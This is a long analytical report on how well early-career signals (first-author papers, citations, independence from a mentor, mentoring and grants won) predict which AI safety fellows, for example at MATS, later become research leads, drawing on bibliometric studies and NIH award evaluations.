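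This result may still overstate how well the proxy predicts grants. Michelson doesn't mention stopping the count of papers when a researcher received a grant, so some of the papers may have come after the grant they are supposed to predict. This would affect last-author papers most, because a grant pays for staff, and the grant holder is then last author on their papers. Michelson also couldn't identify people who had left research. They would have few papers and no grant, so part of the gap between 23% and 83% may just be the difference between people who stayed in research and people who left.

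### Papers from earlier in a career

Holders of career awards are well past the stage of most AI safety fellows. Van Dijk, Manor and Carey (2014), in *Publication metrics and success on the academic job market*, started closer to the beginning, with more than 25,000 scientists who first published between 1996 and 2000. According to Nature's *Computer model predicts academic success*, after 13 years only 6.2% had the three last-author papers that counted as becoming a PI. Van Dijk and colleagues' model used more than 200 measures of each scientist's record, and its AUC was 0.83, as Vence reports in *Can Publication Records Predict Future PIs?*

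First-author papers in journals with a high impact factor (many citations per recent paper, on average) mattered most. Austin (2014), a Science Careers columnist, tried a simplified version of the model, in which one more first-author paper raised the odds of becoming a PI by 17%, about as much as eight more middle-author papers. Scientists who became PIs without ever publishing in a high-impact journal had twice as many first-author papers as those who didn't become PIs, which suggests that writing more first-author papers can make up for not publishing in prestigious journals.

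An AUC of 0.83 is high, but it was measured across a very mixed group. Peter van den Besselaar, who studies the management of science, told Nature that it is fairly easy to tell low performers who will leave academia from high performers who may become PIs. It is hard to predict who will succeed among the top 15%, fewer than half of whom become PIs. A selective fellowship chooses most of its fellows from something like that top group, so the AUC among fellows is probably lower.

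The data also had a flaw that probably made prediction look easier. Van Dijk and colleagues took their publication records from PubMed, which covers medicine much better than some other parts of biology. Engler and Husemann (2014), in *Data constraints, bias and the (mis-)use of scientometrics for predicting academic success*, found that PubMed did not index three quarters of the leading journals in biodiversity conservation. An ecologist in these data may seem to have published little early on, and may also fall short of three last-author papers, because PubMed missed some of their work. Since the gap lowers both the proxy and the outcome, the two can look more closely linked than they are. This could easily happen in AI safety, where a database of journal and conference papers would miss researchers who publish mainly blog posts or company reports, both as fellows and later as leads.

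Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*, defined success by the job a person later held rather than by authorship. Of 363 people who had completed biomedical PhDs at one Colorado campus, only 40 had become professors at universities that grant PhDs. Each additional first-author paper from the PhD multiplied the odds of becoming a professor by 1.64, so someone with an 11% chance would have about a 17% chance with one more. Papers on which the person was not first author did not predict the outcome.

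The model was right about 96% of the people it predicted would not become professors, but only 26% of those it predicted would. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because 89% of all the graduates did not become professors.

Most of the model's accuracy came from a graduate's sex and the number of months since graduation. With only those two variables, it flagged 75% of the future professors and 31% of everyone else. Adding first-author papers left the share of future professors flagged unchanged and lowered the share of everyone else to 27%. Time since graduation mattered so much partly because of censoring. The professors had graduated about ten and a half years earlier on average, and the others only about seven, so some of the others may have become professors since.

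Lu and colleagues found a stronger link among 2,284 people who finished a PhD or postdoc at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory between 1997 and 2020. Postdocs with one first-author paper from their time there were 3.2 times as likely to become PIs as those with none, and postdocs with two or more were 6.6 times as likely. These figures don't adjust for anything else. The study measured accuracy with the C-index, which is similar to AUC but measures how well a model predicts which of two people becomes a PI first. A model based on each person's own papers scored 0.69, and adding the rest of the study's data raised the score only to 0.70.

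A second model scored 0.61 using the combined papers of all the PhD students and postdocs trained in the same research group, instead of the person's own record. Productive groups may attract better trainees or train them better, or a well-known group may give its trainees more opportunities. In any of these cases, a fellow's paper is partly evidence about the mentor. Funders would do better to compare fellows who share a mentor, though there will seldom be enough of them.

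### Papers that predict more papers

Some studies of early papers measure later success partly or wholly by publications. In *Predicting Publication Success for Biologists*, Laurance, Useche and colleagues (2013) studied 182 academics on four continents who had completed their PhDs before 2000, and measured success by how much each had published by ten years after the PhD. Of the five factors they tested, the number of papers published before finishing the PhD was the strongest predictor, while university prestige had almost no effect once they accounted for the other factors. They suggested that looking for people who have published "early and often" is an easy way to identify rising stars.

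The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Everyone in the sample was still an academic, so the study doesn't cover promising students who published early and left, nor does it show which academics went on to lead teams. Bruna (2014) objected that readers couldn't judge the advice without more detail on where the scientists worked and what their positions involved. A heavy teaching load, for example, would reduce anyone's output.

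The smallest study had the most dramatic result. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* (Von Bartheld, Houmanfar and Candido, 2015) examined 40 junior faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno, all of whom the university had proposed for a federal program of mentoring and research funding. They counted as successful if they won outside funding and averaged at least one last-author paper a year. Of those with more than six first-author papers in the previous ten years, 93% succeeded, compared with 4% of those with six or fewer.

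No other study here comes close to that, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The 93% is 13 people out of 14, which is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 99%. The cut-off of six was also derived from the same 40 people it was tested on, and von Bartheld and colleagues say it needs checking elsewhere. The program's support makes the result harder to interpret, because half of the group received it, including 11 of the 14 who succeeded, and that half already had somewhat more first-author papers. A fellowship that adopted seven papers as its threshold would be relying on a number that may not hold even at another university.

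### Where early papers did not predict

Brass and colleagues studied 255 graduates of two leading US programs for physician-scientists, who train as both doctors and researchers. They added the number of PhD papers, the number of first-author papers and the journals' impact factors to a model that already included grades, test scores and the admissions committee's ratings. The model still couldn't predict which graduates would end up in academia, government, a research institute or industry rather than in private practice or a field such as consulting.

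This outcome is a poor measure of research leadership, because a professor who runs a large laboratory and one who does little research count as the same success. The graduates had also all passed a demanding selection and completed a PhD, and the full group from the two programs averaged 2.2 first-author papers, so range restriction may have hidden a real link. Brass and colleagues acknowledge that 255 people may be too few. Their result is most relevant to a funder who wants to know whether fellows will stay in research, because many people who can publish would rather do something else.

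Aaron, Haung and colleagues (2026), in *Otolaryngology Surgeon‐Scientists*, found a link in the opposite direction. They surveyed ear, nose and throat surgeons with NIH funding, and 46 replied. Surgeons who had published more in medical school were less likely to have held an R01 grant (odds ratio 0.37). They found no link between holding an R01 and the number of papers from residency, the hospital training that follows medical school.

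The evidence is too weak to conclude that early papers do harm. The confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.97, just below 1, which would mean no effect, and the result came from a search through many possible predictors, which makes a chance finding more likely. Everyone surveyed also already had NIH funding, and selecting people this way can produce a negative correlation by itself, as it can with fellows admitted despite low test scores.

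Aaron and colleagues say residency programs use medical students' papers as a proxy for how competitive an applicant is. Students who know this have a reason to publish whether or not they want a research career. The survey *Factors Impacting Academic Productivity and Satisfaction of Surgeon-scientists* found only a faint positive link between first- or senior-author papers published during training and later grants, with a rate ratio of 1.06. Surgeons with a research degree had won about four times as many grants as those without one. A degree takes years, so it may be a better sign than a paper that someone wants to do research.

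### Citations and the h-index

Citations give some indication of whether other researchers found the work useful, so they might seem a better proxy than paper counts. The h-index combines paper and citation counts, and several teams have tried to predict it. In 2012, Acuna, Allesina and Kording published a formula in Nature that explained 67% of the variation in scientists' h-indices five years ahead and 48% ten years ahead. Dong, Johnson and Chawla explained 92% at five years in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (2016).

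Penner and colleagues objected in 2013 that such figures overstate how predictable careers are. An h-index cannot fall, so a scientist's future h-index includes the present one, and a model can score well by relying on citations the scientist already has.

Suppose the h-indices of a group of established scientists have a standard deviation of 8, and over the next five years each rises by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3. Today's h-index would explain 64 / (64 + 9), or 88%, of the variation in h-index five years from now, even though nobody could predict any of the rises. In a group of fellows who have barely begun to publish, the standard deviation of today's h-indices might be only 1. With the same random rises, today's h-index would then explain just 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of the later variation.

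The example shows why we can learn so little about fellows from a high score for established scientists. A fairer test would be to predict only the rise in h-index, or only the citations to papers written after the prediction. The outcome in von Bartheld and colleagues' study was not an h-index, so the h-index had no built-in advantage as a predictor, and it was of little use. Successful faculty had started with an average h-index of 12.0 and the rest with 10.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

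Citations have other drawbacks for a yearly renewal. They arrive later than papers, as they did in the MATS cohorts, and a famous co-author may account for many of a fellow's early citations. In van Dijk and colleagues' model, the citations a paper received beyond its journal's norm mattered much less than the journal itself.

### Ability, or what committees reward

First-author papers predict who becomes a PI, possibly because they reflect qualities such as skill, persistence or the ability to see a project through. The people who hand out jobs and grants may also simply count papers, in which case papers would predict success even if they didn't indicate who would lead research well.

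Hiring committees reward publications. In *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market*, Fernandes, Sarabipour and colleagues (2020) asked applicants for faculty jobs about their records and results. Applicants who had been first author on a paper in Cell, Nature or Science received offers from a median of 11% of their applications, compared with 2% for the rest. Such a paper was not essential, since 58% of all respondents had at least one offer and only 26% were an author of any kind on a paper in those journals. But the gap is large, and committees can see a journal's name without reading the paper.

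The greater weight of the journal in van Dijk and colleagues' model is evidence for the same conclusion. If good work got people hired, unusually well-cited papers in ordinary journals should have helped more than they did, although the citations may have come too late for committees to notice. Women were also less likely than men with the same publication record to become PIs, so the outcome partly reflects how institutions treat people. In a comment on Nature's report, one reader, Sui Huang, called the prediction self-fulfilling because editors and recruiters share the same standards. In the press release *Success for scientists in the academic job market is highly predictable* (2014), van Dijk instead took the results as a sign that scientists advance on merit, but warned that such a filter would miss some who are ahead of their time.

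Committees don't follow the numbers mechanically, though. *Predicting the results of evaluation procedures of academics* analyzes about 600 promotions at CNRS, the French national research agency. The h-index, the best of eight indicators, correctly predicted 48% of them, compared with 30% by chance. It should have done far better if committees relied only on such counts. They may know things about candidates that no count captures, or they may be inconsistent.

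Both explanations are probably partly true, and no study here separates them. That would require an outcome judged by people who had not seen the publication list, such as how well a team does under its new leader.

Why papers predict who becomes a PI matters more for AI safety than for biology. If papers reveal ability, they should also predict who will start an organisation or run a team at a company, but they may not if they mainly help people get past faculty committees, because a founder has to persuade donors and colleagues instead. The closest thing to evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, whose model based on a person's own papers scored 0.69 for becoming a PI but only 0.53 for going into industry research, which is barely better than guessing. The industry outcome covers anyone who took a research job, not just those who led a team, so papers might still help predict leadership.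 But a funder can't assume that a proxy calibrated on professors will work for company research leads or founders.

### What a paper shows when AI does part of the work

What a paper indicates about a researcher was changing before AI systems could help to write one. The average number of authors on papers from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory more than doubled between 1995 and 2020, and researchers in the later cohorts had fewer first-author papers than those in the earliest cohort. Elsewhere, candidates' publication counts rose. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which newly recruited evolutionary biologists averaged 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. A threshold based on the 2005 recruits would have been far too low by 2013.

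AI could change it much faster. Current systems can write code, run experiments, search the literature and draft the text, which is much of what a first author used to do. Hao and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, found that scientists who used AI in their research published more papers and became project leaders more than a year sooner than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that AI made them leaders, because scientists with more money, skill or ambition may have adopted it first. Much of the AI in that study is also machine learning used as a research method, for example to analyse data, which takes expertise. An assistant that drafts a fellow's paper might have quite different effects.

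Funders mainly need to know whether AI helps future leads and other fellows equally. In the invented cohort, 70% of future leads and 20% of other fellows had a paper, and a fellow with a paper had a 28% chance of becoming a lead. Suppose AI raises those shares to 90% and 60%, while the number of future leads stays the same. Then 18 leads and 108 others have a paper, and the chance for a fellow with a paper falls to 14%. The chance for a fellow without a paper also falls, from 4% to about 3%. A paper would still be a useful sign, but mainly because a fellow without one would be unlikely to become a lead.

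AI could also make papers a better sign of who will become a research lead. A fellow who hands routine work to AI has more time to choose a question, judge the results and decide what to do next, and those tasks are closer to a research lead's job than debugging code is. If future leads make the best use of that time, their papers might stand out more than before to someone who reads them, though not in a simple count of papers. It is also unclear whether skill at directing AI systems carries over to directing people.

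It is too early to know whether papers written with today's AI systems still predict research leadership, because the fellows who wrote them have not had time to become research leads. For now, the safest comparisons are between fellows in the same cohort, who had roughly the same tools, although some will have used them much more than others. Author lists don't show who proposed the question or which parts of the work the fellow, the mentor and AI systems each did, but a program can record this while people still remember it. If papers stop predicting leadership, evaluators could use those records to check whether papers on questions the fellow chose still do.

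## Independence from a former mentor, and mentoring others

Paper counts can't distinguish a strong team member from a future lead, because a first author may have either chosen the research question or carried out a mentor's plan. Last-author papers might help, but fellows have hardly any.

Two other proxies come closer to what a research lead does. One is independence from a former mentor, meaning the researcher has moved on to other questions and collaborators. The other is mentoring others, since supervising people is part of the job.

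Hiring and grant panels look for independence but don't judge it consistently. Studies of grant panels in Sweden found that reviewers tended to see women as dependent on their supervisors and men as independent, even when the men had continued their supervisors' line of research. A measure calculated from publications would at least apply the same rule to everyone.

### Scoring independence from publications

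*Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019) gives the most detailed proposal. It combines four measures of how independent a researcher has become from a former PhD supervisor.

Two of the measures use the researcher's co-author network, which contains the researcher and all their co-authors and links any two people who have written a paper together. The supervisor's centrality is high if the supervisor is linked to many well-connected people. The researcher always scores 1, so a supervisor who also scores close to 1 has written with nearly all the same people. The supervisor's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among the supervisor's co-authors in this network who have also written with each other. A high value suggests that the supervisor belongs to one tight group and that the researcher has found collaborators outside it.

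The other two measures are the share of the researcher's papers written without the supervisor and the share of the researcher's topics on which the supervisor has not worked. To identify topics, van den Besselaar and Sandström collect the researcher's papers and the supervisor's papers from ten years before the researcher's PhD onward. They measure how similar two papers are by the references they share, so two papers with 40 references each, 10 of them in common, have a similarity of 10/40, or 0.25. An algorithm then sorts the papers into clusters, each representing a topic. If the researcher has papers in seven clusters and the supervisor has papers in four of those, the share of topics on which the supervisor has not worked is 3/7, or 43%.

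The overall score is

independence = [(1 − centrality) + clustering + own papers + 2 × own topics] / 4.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström demonstrated it on four researchers whom research managers had considered very promising early in their careers. Researchers A and B worked in one specialty, and C and D in another.

| Researcher | Later job | Supervisor's centrality | Supervisor's clustering | Own papers | Own topics | Score |
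|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Full professor | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| A | Full professor | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| D | Industry | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| B | Industry | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

B had published about as much as A and had far more citations, and D also had more citations than C. In both pairs, the person with more citations left academia, and the person with the higher independence score became a professor.

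That is encouraging, but a random ranking of the four people would put the two professors on top one time in six. The formula also seems to have been fitted to these four people. It counts own topics twice because their values ranged only from 0 to 0.5, but that measure can go up to 1, so a completely independent researcher could score 1.25. The outcome was an academic career, so it doesn't show whether B, who went to an industrial research laboratory, led a team there, as many research leads in AI safety do.

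Van den Besselaar and Sandström call their work a proof of concept and recommend testing the score on a large sample. A later conference paper, *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022), reports that such indicators can be calculated on a large scale. The main difficulty is finding out who supervised whom, so the paper suggests using the person's most frequent co-author during the PhD instead.

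A fellowship knows who its mentors are, but its fellows have too few papers for this measure to work well. If a fellow's only paper was written with the mentor and one colleague, all three have written with each other. The mentor's centrality is then 1, which indicates complete dependence, and the mentor's clustering coefficient is also 1, which indicates complete independence. The fellow has never published without the mentor, yet gets an overall score of 0.25, nearly twice B's.

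### The paper without a supervisor

The European Research Council, a large public funder, uses a much simpler test for its Starting Grants. Applicants show independence by having at least one paper without their former PhD supervisor as a co-author. Van den Besselaar and Sandström think this test is easy to game, because a supervisor who knows the rule can stay off a paper. In applicants' CVs, they found that some papers listed as supervisor-free had a co-supervisor as an author.

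The test can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. A quarter of D's papers had neither supervisor as an author, so D would have passed easily. But all of those papers were on topics where the supervisors had started publishing years earlier.

A fellowship that rewarded papers published without the mentor as a coauthor would create the same incentive. Mentors could help their fellows by taking their own names off papers they had contributed to, and fellows with more scrupulous mentors would look less independent. Author lists would also be less accurate records of who did what.

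### How far from the mentor is best

Both the score and the European test assume that more distance from a supervisor is better. The largest study of the question suggests that this is true only up to a point. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, analyzed more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped each pair's papers into topics, using the fact that later work tends to cite related papers together. A topic is new if the mentee has published on it and the mentor has not. The ratio of new topics is

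*R* = number of new topics / number of all the mentee's topics.

Suppose a former fellow has published on five topics, and the mentor has published on three of them. Then *R* = 2/5 = 0.4. *R* ranges from 0, for a mentee who has published only on the mentor's topics, to 1, for one who shares no topics with the mentor.

Xing and colleagues compared the most-cited fifth of mentees with all mentees. The most-cited group were more likely to combine their mentor's topics with new ones. They were also more likely to exceed any given value of *R* up to about 0.7 or 0.8, but less likely to exceed higher values.

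The main result uses a different measure, the average distance between the mentor's papers and the mentee's in the network of papers cited together. In all three fields, mentees were cited most when their work was a moderate distance from their mentor's, and less when it was closer or farther away. The pattern held when Xing and colleagues measured distance by the wording of titles and abstracts, and when they adjusted for the mentee's output and the mentor's citations. Mentees who eventually overtook their mentors often began with topics on which the mentor had published relatively little, and branched out from those topics.

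Mentees who co-authored heavily with their mentors had lower long-run citations. In chemistry and neuroscience this applied to papers written together after the mentee's first five years, and in physics to papers from the first five years. But mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentors had higher citations in every field. Success therefore went with keeping the mentor's network while relying less on the mentor. This is compatible with the earlier finding that young scientists who publish with a leading scientist tend to do well, at least outside physics.

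These results concern citations, not research leadership, and the analysis covers only people with careers of 30 years or more. It excludes anyone who became independent early and then had to leave science, so Xing and colleagues can't estimate how risky early independence is. A funder also couldn't calculate *R* for current fellows, because the study counts a topic only if it contains at least ten of the pair's papers, which means a new topic needs ten papers by the mentee. A fellow with four good papers on an original question would get no credit for it.

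### Independence in doctoral theses

Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, measured independence at an earlier stage, among French doctoral students. They compared the abstracts of 42,630 science and engineering theses with the abstracts of papers the students' supervisors published at around the same time. An algorithm scored how similar the abstracts were, and a student's independence was 1 minus the similarity to the supervisor's closest paper.

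In one example, a supervisor had written a paper on inflatable tubes. One student's thesis, on the buckling of pressurized tubes, had a similarity of 0.942 to that paper, and so an independence of 0.058. A thesis by another of the supervisor's students, on modelling the growth of marine organisms on offshore structures, had a similarity of 0.848 and an independence of 0.152, which is high for this group.

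Independence predicted very little about who stayed in academia. Students who were one standard deviation more independent were one percentage point more likely to have an academic career, and 49% of all the students had one. Most of the difference was between the least independent quarter of students and everyone else, who were about three points more likely to stay. Above that quarter, more independence made no clear difference. Students who had published during the PhD were 31 points more likely to stay. That comparison favors publishing, because the study counted people as having an academic career if they published at least one article with an academic affiliation in the following years, and people who already publish are likely to do so again.

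Among the students who stayed, the more independent ones published slightly more over the next five years, but a one-standard-deviation increase in independence was associated with 8% fewer citations per article. Patsali and colleagues suggest that the more independent students had to build a reputation in an area where their supervisor's name did not help. A funder that looks at early citations could therefore rate fellows lower for the independence it hopes to see.

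A thesis far from the supervisor's work doesn't prove that the student had the idea, because supervisors sometimes ask students to explore a new area for them. Students of less-cited supervisors with fewer collaborators also scored as more independent, perhaps because they had less to gain from staying close to their supervisor's work. In a fellowship, a project far from the mentor's work could similarly mean that the mentor was a poor match for it.

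### The networks of physicists who became PIs

Unlike these studies, *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) used becoming a PI as its outcome, counting a physicist as a PI after three last-author papers. It followed the co-author networks of 35,708 physicists from the fifth to the fifteenth year after their first paper. For each year, it recorded how many co-authors a physicist had and how many of those co-authors had worked with each other, adjusting both for the number of papers. It then sorted the physicists into ten groups whose networks had developed in similar ways.

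The group most likely to become PIs started with loose networks, in which few co-authors had worked with each other. Their networks then quickly became tighter and grew faster than their output would predict. The more successful groups generally had moderately connected networks by year 15, including some whose networks had started tight and loosened.

This looks like a researcher gathering people from different places into a team, but it may be a result of becoming a PI rather than an early sign of it. Someone who starts a laboratory in year nine hires students and postdocs, who then write papers with each other, and that would make the network both larger and tighter. She and colleagues left out people who became PIs in their first five years, but not those who did so during the ten years they tracked. Their method also split a group only if the two halves differed on at least one career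 outcome, so the final groups were guaranteed to differ in some way.

An evaluator could see a loose network at year five, before most of this happens. But some of the less successful groups also started with loose networks, and most renewal decisions come before year five.

### Independence during and after a fellowship

How independent a fellow can be depends partly on the mentor's rules. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists the arrangements for different streams, which are groups of fellows working with one or more mentors on a shared agenda. In one cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the project's direction and fellows decide how to carry it out. In a stream on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm), the mentor proposes several projects by default, but fellows can pitch their own. If fellows in the control stream produce work further from their mentor's agenda,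 they may simply have had more choice.

The first project after the fellowship is a fairer test, because the mentor no longer sets the rules. The program could ask each former fellow who proposed the question, what part the mentor played, and whether anyone else worked under the fellow's direction. It could then ask the mentor the same questions separately and compare the answers. This is harder to manipulate than an author list because both people would have to give the same false account, though a mentor who wants to help a former fellow might do so.

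Even an accurate record of independence would miss some future research leads. A fellow who joins the mentor's team at a company, works on the mentor's agenda for four years and then takes charge of half the team would look dependent by every measure in this section. This may be a common route to research leadership in AI safety. A lack of independence should therefore count less against a fellow than independence counts in their favor.

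### Whether early mentoring predicts leadership

Mentoring is a more direct sign, because someone who supervises a researcher is already doing part of a research lead's job. But the best-known studies of mentoring in science mostly measure what mentors do for their students, not whether people who mentor early go on to lead.

*The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) is, as its title suggests, about how protégés fare. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) also studied protégés, using long-term data on outstanding US scholars, and according to Patsali and colleagues found that protégés who pursued their own research ideas were more likely to excel. That finding supports independence as a proxy, but it has no bearing on whether a fellow who takes on a mentee will become a lead.

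In *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, Hong, Liu and Ni (2026) studied 250,838 pairs of PhD advisors and students at US universities. Students of early-career advisors published more and had better odds of a US faculty job within five years than students of mid- or late-career advisors. Senior advisors had other advantages, such as passing on their collaborators. These results are mildly reassuring for fellowships that use early-career mentors, although a junior professor has much more experience than someone who finished a fellowship last year.

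Data on PhD advisors can't show whether early mentoring predicts leadership, because most advisors already lead research. A test would need to start with people at the same career stage who don't yet lead anything, record which ones have begun to supervise someone, and follow both groups for years. Even a strong link wouldn't show that a program could create more research leads by giving every fellow someone to mentor, because organisations ask people who already seem capable to mentor.

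### Alumni who now lead or mentor

Some MATS alumni have clearly become leaders, and at least two have returned as mentors.

| Alumnus | MATS cohort | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | Founded Apollo Research and runs it; MATS mentor |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 | Founded the research organisation Timaeus and runs it |
| Lisa Thiergart | Winter 2022–23 | Research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then senior director at the SL5 Task Force |
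| Joseph Bloom | 5.0 | Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Alex Cloud | 6.0 | Co-mentor from the start of the next cohort; took a job at Anthropic |

Most of these examples come from pages meant to attract applicants. The mentor Alex Turner lists Thiergart and Cloud among the successes of his stream, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* introduces Hobbhahn as an alumnus and mentor. The examples show that a fellow can become a lead within a few years, but not how often this happens.

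Three of the 58 fellows in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort are in the table, so at least 5% took on a leading role within about four years. The true share could be much higher, since nobody has published what all 58 are doing. The cohort size comes from MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, a profile of the Timaeus founder.

MATS's figure of about 10% for founders covers more people, but both its wording and the group it describes have changed. *Apply to MATS 9.0* limits the figure to alumni who finished before 2025, while *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* mentions no cut-off date. If the later figure includes recent fellows, who have had little time to found anything, the two figures can't be compared.

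Not all founders lead research. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, argues that the field gives founders too little status compared with researchers. He counts research organisations such as Apollo and training programs such as BlueDot and MATS among the field's successes. Someone who builds a training program may never direct a research project and still do more for AI safety than most research leads.

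These cases are little help in judging the proxy. Cloud became a co-mentor almost immediately after his fellowship, so his mentoring could serve as an early sign, but his career since then is still too short to judge. Hobbhahn's mentoring would be an early sign only if it came before he founded Apollo.

Better data would be easy to collect. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The published results cover papers, funding and type of employer, but not whether alumni supervise anyone or lead a team. Two more questions, asking whether and when alumni began doing each, would begin to fill the gap, though the alumni who answer such surveys tend to be the more successful ones.

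### A closer proxy, but a later and rarer one

Critics could object that mentoring isn't really a proxy for leadership because it is already part of leading. If a program counts someone as a research lead once they direct the research of at least two people, a former fellow who mentors two new fellows for a summer already qualifies. Mentoring would then predict leadership partly because the definitions overlap. A program can avoid this by requiring leads to direct other people's work for longer, such as two years, and by excluding anyone who already meets that requirement when it records the proxy.

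Mentoring is attractive as a sign of research leadership because it involves judging someone else's ideas, noticing when a project is failing and deciding what to do next, none of which a first-author paper shows. How much of this a mentor does depends on the role. In the largest MATS stream, the primary mentor has normally proposed the project and makes the main decisions at key stages, while co-mentors may only attend meetings and give feedback when needed. A program should record these roles separately, since a primary mentor does something close to a research lead's job and a co-mentor may not.

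The drawback is that few fellows will have mentored anyone by the time of a renewal decision. In the invented cohort of 200 fellows, 20 of whom eventually become leads, suppose that ten have mentored someone within three years and that six of those ten become leads.

| Proxy in the invented cohort | Fellows flagged | Later leads among them | Chance that a flagged fellow leads | Sensitivity | AUC |
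|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper within 18 months | 50 | 14 | 28% | 70% | 0.75 |
| Mentoring within three years | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30% | 0.64 |

Mentoring is a much more informative sign than papers for the ten people who have done it, but 14 of the 20 future leads had not mentored anyone, so it is worse for ranking the whole cohort. It would be only slightly better for estimating how many leads a new cohort will produce. With 100 fellows, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, compared with 17 for papers, and the funder would have to wait twice as long for the data.

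Mentoring can also become a weaker sign of leadership if programs run short of mentors. Suppose the invented program expands and picks 20 more of its former fellows to mentor, more or less at random. Only one or two of them would be future leads. The chance that a former fellow who mentors will become a lead would fall from 60% to about 25%, slightly below the figure for a paper. The fellows would be no different, but a funder who saw three times as many alumni mentoring might think the program had become much better at producing leaders.

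Mentoring roles at MATS have become more competitive. According to Kidd, the program accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Alumni who become MATS mentors now have therefore passed a selection that the first mentors did not face. But the number of places has also grown, from 17 mentors for 58 fellows in winter 2022–23 to 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. At that ratio, many mentors must supervise only one fellow or share several, while one of the busiest has worked with about 60 over the years.

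Newer programs may still be accepting nearly everyone who offers to mentor. An evaluator comparing mentoring across years or programs therefore needs to know how many people applied to mentor and how many were accepted, as well as how many former fellows now mentor.

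## Grants and fellowships won

How well a grant indicates leadership depends partly on how many people applied and how many the funder accepted. A grant also brings money, unlike a paper or a mentoring role. Reviewers may have recognised someone who was going to lead research anyway, or the money may have paid for the time and staff that turned the winner into a lead. A grant can help predict who will lead in either case, but the difference matters when a fellowship takes credit for the grants its fellows win. If the money was the main cause, the next applicant on the list might also have become a lead if funded.

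### Winners and losers of the K99 award

The US National Cancer Institute's evaluation of its K99 award gives mixed evidence from a simple comparison. Schmidt and colleagues compared people who won the award between 2007 and 2017 with people who applied and never won. Review panels usually discuss only the better half of applications, so the unsuccessful applicants are divided into those whose applications were discussed and those whose were not. The evaluation also included holders of the F32, an NIH postdoctoral fellowship that provides no money for independent work afterwards. The table gives results up to late 2022, with the last column calculated from the other two.

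| Group | Applied for a research project grant | Won an R01 or equivalent | Winners as a share of those who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| K99 winners | 89.8% | 65.6% | 73% |
| Discussed but not funded | 55.9% | 32.4% | 58% |
| Not discussed | 47.7% | 18.6% | 39% |
| F32 holders | 38.1% | 20.7% | 54% |

Among unsuccessful K99 applicants, 32.4% of those whom a panel had discussed later won an R01, compared with 18.6% of the rest. Neither group received any K99 money, so the award can't have caused the gap. The reviewers must have been responding to something associated with later success. It may have been ability, but the discussed applicants also tended to work at institutions with more cancer research funding.

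The 33-point gap between K99 winners and the discussed applicants is harder to interpret, because the winners had both better scores and the grant. More than half of the gap comes from people who never applied for a project grant. If the discussed applicants had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 52% would have won an R01. That estimate may be too high, because the people who didn't apply might have done worse than those who did.

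NIH created the K99 award partly to help researchers become independent sooner, and it doesn't seem to have done so. K99 winners took an average of ten years from the PhD to their first R01, the same as F32 holders and the discussed applicants. But 95% of the 193 winners who answered a survey said the award made them more competitive for an independent position.

Reviewers also scored each application on five criteria: the candidate, the career development plan, the research plan, the mentor and the research environment. Among discussed applications, the research plan score had the strongest correlation with the overall score (0.78), ahead of the candidate (0.65), the mentor (0.55) and the environment (0.49). Applications with an excellent research plan were generally good enough to fund whatever their other scores. The correlations for mentor and environment were weaker partly because reviewers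 rated nearly everyone highly on both, so those scores differed little between applicants.

A K99 is therefore mainly a sign that a panel liked a research plan, which the applicant's mentor may have helped shape. Schmidt and colleagues did not report whether people with better-rated plans later had better careers.

### Comparing fellowship applicants with similar scores

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, tried to isolate the effect of the F32 fellowship. Among people who applied between 1996 and 2008, 19.2% of those who received the fellowship had won an R01 at least four years later, compared with 8.8% of those who did not receive it.

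A near-miss study compares people just above the funding line with people just below it. If reviewers can't score precisely enough to separate the two groups, the choice between them is close to random, and any later difference should be due to the award. Heggeness and colleagues decided that the method would not work here because staff at the NIH institutes often depart from the reviewers' ranking. About one applicant in eight received a decision that didn't follow from their score. Someone who won from below the line may have had a strength that the staff noticed but their score didn't reflect.

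Heggeness and colleagues dropped the applicants with the worst scores, which narrowed the gap in later R01 grants to 20.4% of fellows against 12.2% of unsuccessful applicants. They then matched each fellow with similar people who didn't win a fellowship, and estimated that the fellowship raised the chance of an R01 by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on which traits they matched. Their earlier working paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), put the effect at 4.6 to 6.1 points, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. It would also be too high if the staff were good at spotting promise that the records don't show. Heggeness and colleagues suspect it is too low, because some unsuccessful applicants will have found similar support elsewhere.

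On these figures, fellowship holders with good scores would have won at least four in ten of their extra R01s without the fellowship. The fellowship had a larger effect on persistence, reducing the share of people who never applied for another NIH grant by 7 to 10 percentage points.

### Narrow winners in the Netherlands

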